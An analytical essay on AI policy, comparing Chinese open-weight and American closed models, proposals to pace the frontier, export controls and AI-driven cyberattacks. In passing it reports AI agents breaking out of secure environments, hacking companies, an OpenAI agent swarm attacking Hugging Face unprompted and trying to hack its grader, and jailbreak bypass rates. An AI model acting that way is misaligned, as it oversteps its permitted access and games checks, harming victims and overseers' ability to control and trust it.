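Most of the evidence on caution compares Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones. Anthropic's May paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had done so for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) dangers. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused far fewer requests about CBRN weapons than American models did.

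Anthropic competes with these companies and chose which findings to cite, but later government tests support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block offensive hacking and that it helped without objecting. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model, and 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reports. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself once someone had given it a target and a way into the network, but Moonshot still published the model's weights.

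The American models in that test were much better at hacking, so by capability alone they were more dangerous, but their developers can refuse requests and close accounts. The defenders' claim about caution is well supported when caution means preventing misuse by customers, though how well it holds varies among Chinese developers and over time. Moonshot later removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai helped write a framework for managing the risks of open models. Better safeguards at release would help only a little, however, because users of open models can train them away.

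The leaders have a worse record on another kind of caution, keeping control of their own systems. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, points to a series of incidents shortly before September 2026 in which AI agents disobeyed instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Hyams links to news reports, including one about Google's Gemini hacking three companies. Hyams sits on the board of a campaign group that supports AI regulation. A list of incidents also doesn't show how often they happen. Chinese developers may have had fewer such incidents because their models are weaker, or may have disclosed fewer.

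Even so, the incidents matter because the most serious version of the argument is about who will build AI powerful enough to escape control. A company's success at refusing dangerous requests is weak evidence that it could contain such a system. The evidence supports keeping today's dangerous abilities on the servers of companies that restrict them, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that those companies can safely build something far more capable.

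### Blocking the followers' routes

Anthropic's most direct answer to the ratchet objection is to stop followers from catching up. If followers depend on American chips and the outputs of American models, governments can cut off both, and the leaders can advance without passing their gains on to followers. Amodei thinks that holding back Chinese training would also help limit misuse by weakening models that are beyond the reach of American law.

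The invented example from the last section shows what this would have to achieve. The frontier starts at 100 points and gains 2 a month without racing or 3 with it. Suppose that blocking the followers' routes lengthens their lag from 4 months to 12. The table gives the capability of the best open model.

| | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, routes open | 124 | 160 | 196 |
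| Racing, routes blocked | 100 | 136 | 172 |
| No racing, routes open | 116 | 140 | 164 |
| No racing, routes blocked | 100 | 124 | 148 |

For the first two years, open models are weaker if racing is combined with blocking the routes than if neither happens. This advantage disappears after 28 months, because a fixed delay can't indefinitely offset faster progress at the frontier. To preserve it, governments would have to keep lengthening the delay.

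Blocking the routes also has a larger effect when the leaders don't race. From the second year on, open models are weakest in the bottom row, so blocking is not an argument for racing. It makes racing less harmful, but it also makes slowing down safer, because the leaders can pause for longer without losing their lead. In his September essay, Amodei proposes combining a slowdown with blocking. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asks the US government to keep refusing to sell powerful chips to China and to act against smuggling and remote access.

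The figures hold only if blocking works on every follower, and it would not. Chip export controls do not restrict open models from American companies such as Amazon and Meta. Only the testing that Amodei proposes would apply to them.

Blocking may also make it harder to get China to agree to that testing. Amodei wants Chinese developers to accept the same tests as everyone else, but he also asks the United States to deny them chips. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". A state newspaper has its own reasons to print that view, but a Chinese official who shared it would have little reason to accept limits designed in Washington. Anthropic argues that China will be more willing to bargain if it is further behind.

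## The case for slowing the leaders

Pacing means that a company advances frontier capability more slowly than it could. Critics such as Leavy call it a gift to China. Its supporters have two main answers, either of which could be right without the other. The first is that followers would slow down too, because they depend on the leaders. The second is that American companies have enough spare compute to slow down and still stay ahead.

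Around the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

### Whether followers would slow down too

*America First*, partly a response to that letter, questions the common assumption that pacing needs a treaty with China. It argues that if Chinese developers mostly copy American advances, they can race to keep up but can't take the lead when the leaders slow down, and slowing American models alone would also slow open models elsewhere.

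The essay calls this speculation, and its evidence is mostly social media posts. It also acknowledges that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques that American developers now use, so some of the learning goes the other way. It would help a great deal to know how much of each non-American release comes from public demonstrations of what American models can do.

The essay also raises the possibility that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly while improving their models internally at nearly the same speed. Followers would have less to distil, and the leaders would keep their lead. But the frontier includes unreleased models, so it would keep advancing, and a thief could still take what the companies held back. Slower releases might satisfy people who mainly worry about what anyone can download, but they would do little to address fears of losing control of AI,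 since several of the accidents that made pacing popular in 2026 involved unreleased models.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think the important question is how large the gap between the United States and China would be if American companies slowed down, and that the present lag tells us little about this.

The earlier invented example shows the difference. With the leaders at 136 points and the followers four months behind at 124, both gaining 3 points a month, suppose the leaders slow to 1 point a month instead of stopping. If the followers make all their progress on their own, they keep gaining 3 points a month and draw level after six months. If they can only repeat what the leaders did four months earlier, they reach 136 after four months, when the leaders are at 140, and from then on they stay 4 points behind. Someone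 who measured only the lag before the slowdown couldn't tell these two cases apart. (See *What a constant lag implies when the frontier speeds up or slows*.)

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese AI capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, practice tasks bought for reinforcement learning, espionage, engineers who return from the United States, and the help Chinese developers get from American models.

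If the leaders slowed down, only some of the capability that Chinese developers get from the United States would shrink. Smuggled chips and practice tasks that developers had already bought would work just as well if Anthropic paused. Distillation and espionage would gradually yield less, because the leaders would have fewer new abilities to copy. So even if most Chinese capability came from the United States, the followers might slow down much less than the leaders. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively fixable. Lifland and colleagues expect pacing in the United States to slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

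### Living off a compute advantage

The second answer would hold even if the followers didn't slow down at all. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's lead over China of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. The idea is older than the slowdown debate. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, a shorter version of the analysis, credits Lennart Heim with making the compute argument in 2025.

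Parrack defines pacing as running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while continuing to deploy models. The estimate of what pacing would cost has four steps.

1. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. (See *Whether chip export controls stop followers from catching up*.)
2. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.
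3. Extra compute lets a company run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so 3.5 times the compute gives research only about 1.9 times as fast, if both companies' models are equally capable.
4. The American company can therefore give up some speed without falling behind.

The figure of 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed does follow the square root of compute, the American company could match the Chinese company's research speed with 29% of its own compute, even if the Chinese company used all its compute for research. With 57%, the American company would have twice the Chinese company's research compute and work about 1.4 times as fast, leaving 43% for safety, security and customers.

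Parrack adds that sprinting can itself cause setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and it notified more than 100 organisations after its agents misbehaved. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and be no slower overall. That depends on whether slower development would have prevented the accidents, and better containment at full speed might also have prevented them. Parrack also thinks a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model's weights overnight, so companies should use some of the time to improve their security.

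One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute when American companies could not. The national figures make this less alarming. If China put half of its AI compute into one research project, an American project could match it with about one-eighteenth of the American total, though a single company would have to commit a larger share of its own chips.

The more serious problem is that export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down, since the whole argument depends on the compute ratio. If the American company's compute edge fell from 3.5 times to 1.75, the square-root rule would cut its speed advantage from 1.9 to about 1.3. Pacing wouldn't shrink the compute edge by itself, because companies could keep buying chips while using fewer of them for research, but it would leave less room for error.

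Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident. If the two countries' models were about equal, the United States could still run roughly nine times as many AI workers, including for military defence. Parrack estimates that if China put half its compute into research and one American company matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left over for everything else. If three American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the figure would be 15. But these comparisons assume equally capable models. If Chinese models pulled well ahead, China would get better research from each chip, and the United States might not catch up even with more chips.

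Parrack's argument weakens the ratchet objection's first premise, that a lead lasts only while the leader keeps advancing. A country with far more compute can keep an advantage for some time without advancing the frontier as fast as possible. The argument is weaker when the open models are made in America.

### What Amodei proposes

Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments changed his mind about a pause.

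Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet.

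Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. The United States and its allies would also try to reach an agreement with China. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown could leave the companies' commercial advantage and the United States' lead intact. He thinks an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

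Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would require every frontier company to admit such evaluators, assess its risks and submit to outside testing. The law would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait itself, and it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

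The November essay also supports the ratchet objection's premise that the wish to lead speeds up the frontier. Amodei thinks Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which its example pushes other companies to take more precautions. He writes that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He has little reason to exaggerate this effect, though he doesn't put a figure on it, and he believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

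The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that rivals can copy both Anthropic's precautions and its speed, and that the precautions are still far from adequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can lead by example from second place, though less powerfully. The argument for Anthropic staying first therefore depends on how much weaker its example would be from second place, which is hard to measure.

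Amodei still rejects stopping altogether. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei tells people who worry about China that the United States has other ways to hold it back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

### How much time the measures would buy

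The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, has estimated the effect of these measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) gives the median results from the group's model for three of them. The figure for a compute cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
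|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait before each new model does AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year |

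The intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress the group expects once AI takes over AI research. Lifland's estimates for the automation of nearly all white-collar work are longer, at about 4 weeks with the 14-day wait and 3.5 to 5 months with the longer wait.

A six-week delay gains only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, and its staff can use the time to find better methods for the delayed run. A waiting period is different because, with every new model, it interrupts the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next.

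All these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The estimate for the 60–90 day wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. But unless the estimates are far too low, the measures Anthropic has adopted fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and only the compute cap comes close.

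Larsen and Dean's cap would work in two stages. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. Companies would then have to move compute away from making models more capable. In one of their examples, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They don't think the year gained this way would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

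Lifland and colleagues had suggested other rules in August. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running models for customers. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The most ambitious would cap the risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors enforce the cap. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system in principle, but think it would take the longest to prepare and be the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

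These rules limit how fast the leaders advance, but most of them leave followers free to copy capabilities the leaders already have. A company that moves compute from research to customers can sell more output, which some customers may be using to distil its models. A waiting period could even favour a follower. Amodei's version of the rule restricts using a new model for frontier research but not selling it. A Chinese developer that got access to the model could use it for research while the American company that built it was still waiting.

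### What would bring China to a deal

Whether a slowdown requires China's participation depends largely on how long it must last. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that American companies could pause for a month without risking their lead, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin by themselves. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably require an agreement with China.

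The argument in *America First* would remove this need only if Chinese developers could make almost no progress on their own. Domestic pacing could therefore slow China and still not be enough.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

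Geoffrey Irving makes a similar proposal for a single company in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). The company would stop training frontier models and move the staff to safety research and products. It would start training again if others did not follow. Irving recognises that such a promise would be difficult to carry out, because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

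Irving was replying to the writer Scott Alexander, who opposes stopping alone without a plan for what to do if the race continues. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that proves impossible, *Against SURA* (2026) recommends that the most safety-minded companies get as far ahead as possible, then stop together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would spend that time on safety research, using their most advanced models. The ratchet objection applies fully to this fallback, because the companies would push the frontier forward until the pause began.

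Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, and use that threat to obtain an agreement that binds both sides. Keeping the export controls, as Amodei wants, makes such an agreement harder to reach, but relaxing them would reduce the American compute advantage that makes slowing down feasible in Parrack's analysis.

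China's first response to the September essay was hostile. Stan reports that the commerce ministry criticised the essay, which Beijing cast as a Cold War script. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". Neither response is good evidence of how China would react to a real offer, because the ministry was answering a plan that would deny China chips and Graylin was giving a commentator's opinion.

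Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing talks between the two governments to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare verification methods. josefely (2026), who thinks a unilateral slowdown doesn't work, surveys such methods in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* An agreement that limited frontier capability in both countries would address the ratchet objection much better than any measure aimed at followers, because it would limit what anyone could later download, whichever country's developers published it.

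### The pauses of 2026

Several leaders' models or training runs did stop in 2026, so one might hope to see whether followers slowed down too.

The first stop was involuntary. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut the models down for everybody because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), and ended after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

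Customers lost access, but the order did not stop Anthropic from training new models. Followers could still learn from other companies' systems. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July, only weeks later, doesn't show that it could manage without American models, because it had probably done most of the training before the shutdown began.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop some reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported at the time. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic and Google were free to continue, so OpenAI's pauses may hardly have slowed the frontier as a whole.

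Even if every leader had paused for eleven days, the effect would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI's May figures, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, imply that the frontier was advancing by about 2 points a month. At that rate, it would advance by less than 1 point in eleven days, which the variation between one follower's release and the next could easily hide.

The effect would also arrive late. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scores 162 on the ECI, a level that an OpenAI model first passed on 23 April, according to a reply to Abu Baker. If followers are four to six months behind, anything they failed to learn because of the September pause would show up between January and April 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released too early to be evidence of whether the pause had an effect.

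Anthropic's six-week delay won't provide a much better test, because the company is continuing its smaller experiments and the delay doesn't apply to its rivals. A useful test would need all the leaders to slow down for longer than the followers' lag, probably at least six months.

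## Whether freely available capability does more harm or good

According to the ratchet objection, it is a harm if racing raises the capability that open models later reach. Many companies and researchers would welcome better open models, even if a race between the leaders had produced them. They made their case most prominently in July 2026, when the US government was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

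### Kimi K3 and the July letters

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and said it would publish the weights by the 27th. Within three days it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had too few computers to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own chips. In 央视网's *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026), a member of Moonshot's technical staff told Chinese state television that the company published them because it wanted to help the whole open-source field advance.

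The prospect of a free model nearly as capable as the best American ones alarmed officials in Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was discussing a ban with a small group of advisers, aiming to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead.

Two groups of companies objected. On 22 July, 179 start-ups warned that a ban would put many of them out of business. Nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open models, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Two days later, Nvidia and Microsoft led a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), that defended open weights in general. The original 25 signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

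By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Amazon, but Anthropic did not. Google and OpenAI initially held back but joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

Most of the companies involved had money at stake. In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, written for the Chinese news service Yicai, 吕 (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and that start-up investors need cheap models for their companies to build on. OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, were preparing to sell shares at valuations that depended on customers paying for closed models.

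### The case for wide access

The letter's economic argument is the least disputed. A business can run a small open model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only for hard problems. It can keep its data on its own computers, and no supplier can raise the price of the open model or withdraw it. Developers who charge for their models also have to compete with free ones. In his reply to the letter, Amodei agreed that open models can expand access, increase competition and give customers more control.

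The signatories also argue that closed models concentrate power and risk. If most of the economy depends on three companies' servers, a break-in or fault at one of them affects a great many people. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), wrote in a July memo to staff that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and that real safety comes from participation, sharing and oversight, not technological barriers. The Chinese government was then considering limits on foreigners' access to the country's best open models, so Tang may have been arguing with it as much as with the US government.

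In November, Tang described AI that improves its own development as a critical path to human-level AI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). Openness lets more people study those risks but also gives more people a system that could cause them.

The letter makes a similar argument about inspection. Outside researchers can examine an open model's weights, find faults and develop safeguards, whereas users of a closed model see only its answers. This helps research, but it does less to protect the public from that particular model, because researchers get the weights when everyone else does. The signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights once they release them.

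Their most contested claim is that open models help defenders. The best example is from July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which fought them off partly with open-weight models, The Decoder reports. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the incident counts against keeping AI closed, since the attacking models were closed. It does show that closed weights don't guarantee safety, and that a weaker model can help against a stronger one. But it is a single case, and Hugging Face has unusual expertise in open models.

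Defenders can also benefit from a closed model, as Mozilla did with Claude Mythos. But a hospital or small software company that was not among Anthropic's chosen partners had to use what it could buy or download.

### Attacks with cheap open models

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. Three weeks earlier, officials had described a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

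The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security teams designed to test defences. A framework connects a language model to hacking tools and has it search everything the target has exposed to the internet. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that these systems work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and cost little to run. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

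The model inside the framework does not have to be very good. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database through a website. Loui says many attackers use older open models, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

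The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attacks exploited were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks also generate a lot of suspicious activity, which makes them easy to detect, though the agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

This is good evidence that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show how much of the increase those models caused. The NCSC blamed the increase on the frameworks being combined with either "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. Without open models, some attackers would have turned to the resellers. That would probably have cost them more, and the companies could have closed any accounts they found being used this way.

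The attacks also give only limited support to the ratchet objection. If older models were good enough to carry out the attacks, slowing the frontier in the autumn of 2026 would not have prevented them, because the attackers already had that capability on their computers. An earlier slowdown might have delayed that capability. Criminals also may not yet have made much use of stronger models such as Kimi K3.

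### What government tests found

The results of the British and American test of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, four days before the model's weights, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). Part of the test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to write an attack, ideally one that could run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On a scale that gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the older GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

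Kimi K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network, which it took over completely in one attempt. But the testers had deliberately left a path through the network, and nobody was defending it. As TechInformed notes, the model also wasn't penalized for commands that would have set off alarms. The result is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a bank with a security team.

CAISI explains that the testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Someone using the public versions would get less help, so a weaker open model may be more useful than a stronger closed one to a criminal who can't get past those safeguards.

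The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. They resisted attempts to trick the model better than other Chinese open models' safeguards did, but users can still remove them. These results show how often a model answers dangerous questions, but not whether its answers would enable someone to make a weapon who otherwise couldn't, which matters most for the ratchet objection.

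### Harm that depends on the level

Some harms depend on how capable the freely available model is, regardless of whether others have better models. If an open model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, a better model in a government laboratory would not take that ability away. Sexualised deepfakes, which CyberScoop lists among the risks of open models, are similar, because a better image generator does not help the victim.

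Suppose that, in the invented example from earlier, help with a biological weapon becomes possible at 130 points.

| | Without racing (2 points a month) | With racing (3 points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier reaches 130 | Month 15 | Month 10 |
| Open models reach 130 | Month 19 | Month 14 |
| Time between the two | 4 months | 4 months |

In this example, racing makes the dangerous ability public five months sooner. If defences take 18 months to build and work starts in month 0, they are ready one month before the ability becomes public without racing, and four months after with it. But if governments start work only after a frontier model has shown the danger, the defences are 14 months late either way. Racing therefore leaves people exposed for longer only if governments would have used those five months to prepare.

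The ratchet objection is strongest for this kind of harm, provided that followers do inherit the leaders' extra speed. It also matters most here that nobody can recall open weights. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for most software, where people can repair the damage and learn from it, but here the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic. The tests that Anthropic wants before release are meant to settle whether a model favours attackers or defenders.

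Hacking also has thresholds, but defenders can often move them by fixing software flaws, and no fix for a new biological virus is as quick. A model that can exploit a particular flaw threatens only the computers that still have it. This is why the NCSC could report a rise in attacks and still say that ordinary precautions would stop nearly all of them. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears away the undergrowth.

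### Harm that depends on the gap

Other harms depend on whether attackers or defenders have better tools. If attackers use open models and defenders use frontier models, racing seems to help because it widens the defenders' lead. This assumes that defenders adopt new models quickly.

David Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker can let a model try thousands of things and ignore the failures, but a hospital that lets a model change its systems risks switching off something a patient needs.

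In the invented example, the defender's advantage is the speed of the frontier multiplied by how much longer the attacker's delay is than the defender's. The results below assume that attackers get each new ability after four months.

| When defenders put a new ability to use | Defender's advantage without racing | Defender's advantage with racing |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 8 points | 12 points |
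| After 4 months | 0 points | 0 points |
| After 6 months | −4 points | −6 points |

Faster progress therefore increases the advantage of whichever side adopts new models sooner. Mozilla resembles the top row, and the healthcare organisation in Argentina probably belongs in the bottom row. Illegal resellers put defenders at a further disadvantage by giving some attackers the leaders' models with little delay. Racing harms organisations that are slow to adopt AI, even when only the gap matters.

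Those delays matter more because AI models are improving quickly. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models completed the hardest hacking test that AISI had built. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, which many will struggle to do.

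Open models are also more likely to limit the power of a few companies when they are nearly as good as the leaders' models. In the example, racing gives the public a better open model but leaves it further behind the leaders. Someone who values open models mainly because they make useful tools cheaper could welcome that result, but someone who wants them to prevent a concentration of power has reason to prefer slower progress at the frontier, even without any fear of misuse.

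## How far open models trail

Recent estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about two to ten months. The estimates differ because analysts use different tests, match models by different rules and count from different dates.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. A test hard enough for the newest models gives almost no information about older ones, so no single benchmark works for long. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring all past models with one benchmark, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

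Epoch AI's index, the ECI, gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. If enough students take more than one exam, a statistician can work out how hard each exam was and how able each student is at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied the idea to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

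1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The two benchmarks below are equally difficult (145.4) but have different slopes.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
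|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI scores rise steeply with capability around a level of 145, but models far above that level all score close to 100%, and models far below it all score close to 0%. WeirdML scores rise more gradually over a wider range of capability.

Epoch AI collects scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was new, Epoch AI found that the length of task a model could complete roughly doubled with each 5-point gain. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

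### Reading a lag from the scores

Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and by May it had an ECI of 151.6. That score is between those of OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was therefore more than eight months behind if matched to GPT-5, or five months behind if matched to Gemini 3 Pro.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that one of these choices overstates the lag and the other understates it. The essay favors fitting smooth trend lines to both groups of models, although these can hide a sudden change of pace. A straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would put Kimi K2.6 just under seven months behind.

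The scores also have wide margins of error, here from 148 to 159. To allow for this, Epoch AI refits the index many times on randomly resampled data. It treats an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better.

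The average lag was four months. The matching rule favors open models, because it counts a model that is probably slightly worse as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The capability gap, which doesn't depend on the matching rule, averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The six-month figure is more consistent with how fast the frontier is advancing. If 8 points were four months of progress, leaders would be gaining 2 points a month. Epoch AI estimates that they have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, 8 points is almost seven months of progress.

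Epoch AI's other estimates use different models, tests and matching rules.

| Published | Comparison | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Undated (data to December 2025) | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
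| October 2026 | Hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged the lag over capability levels instead of days, and its detailed calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Four months is well within that range.

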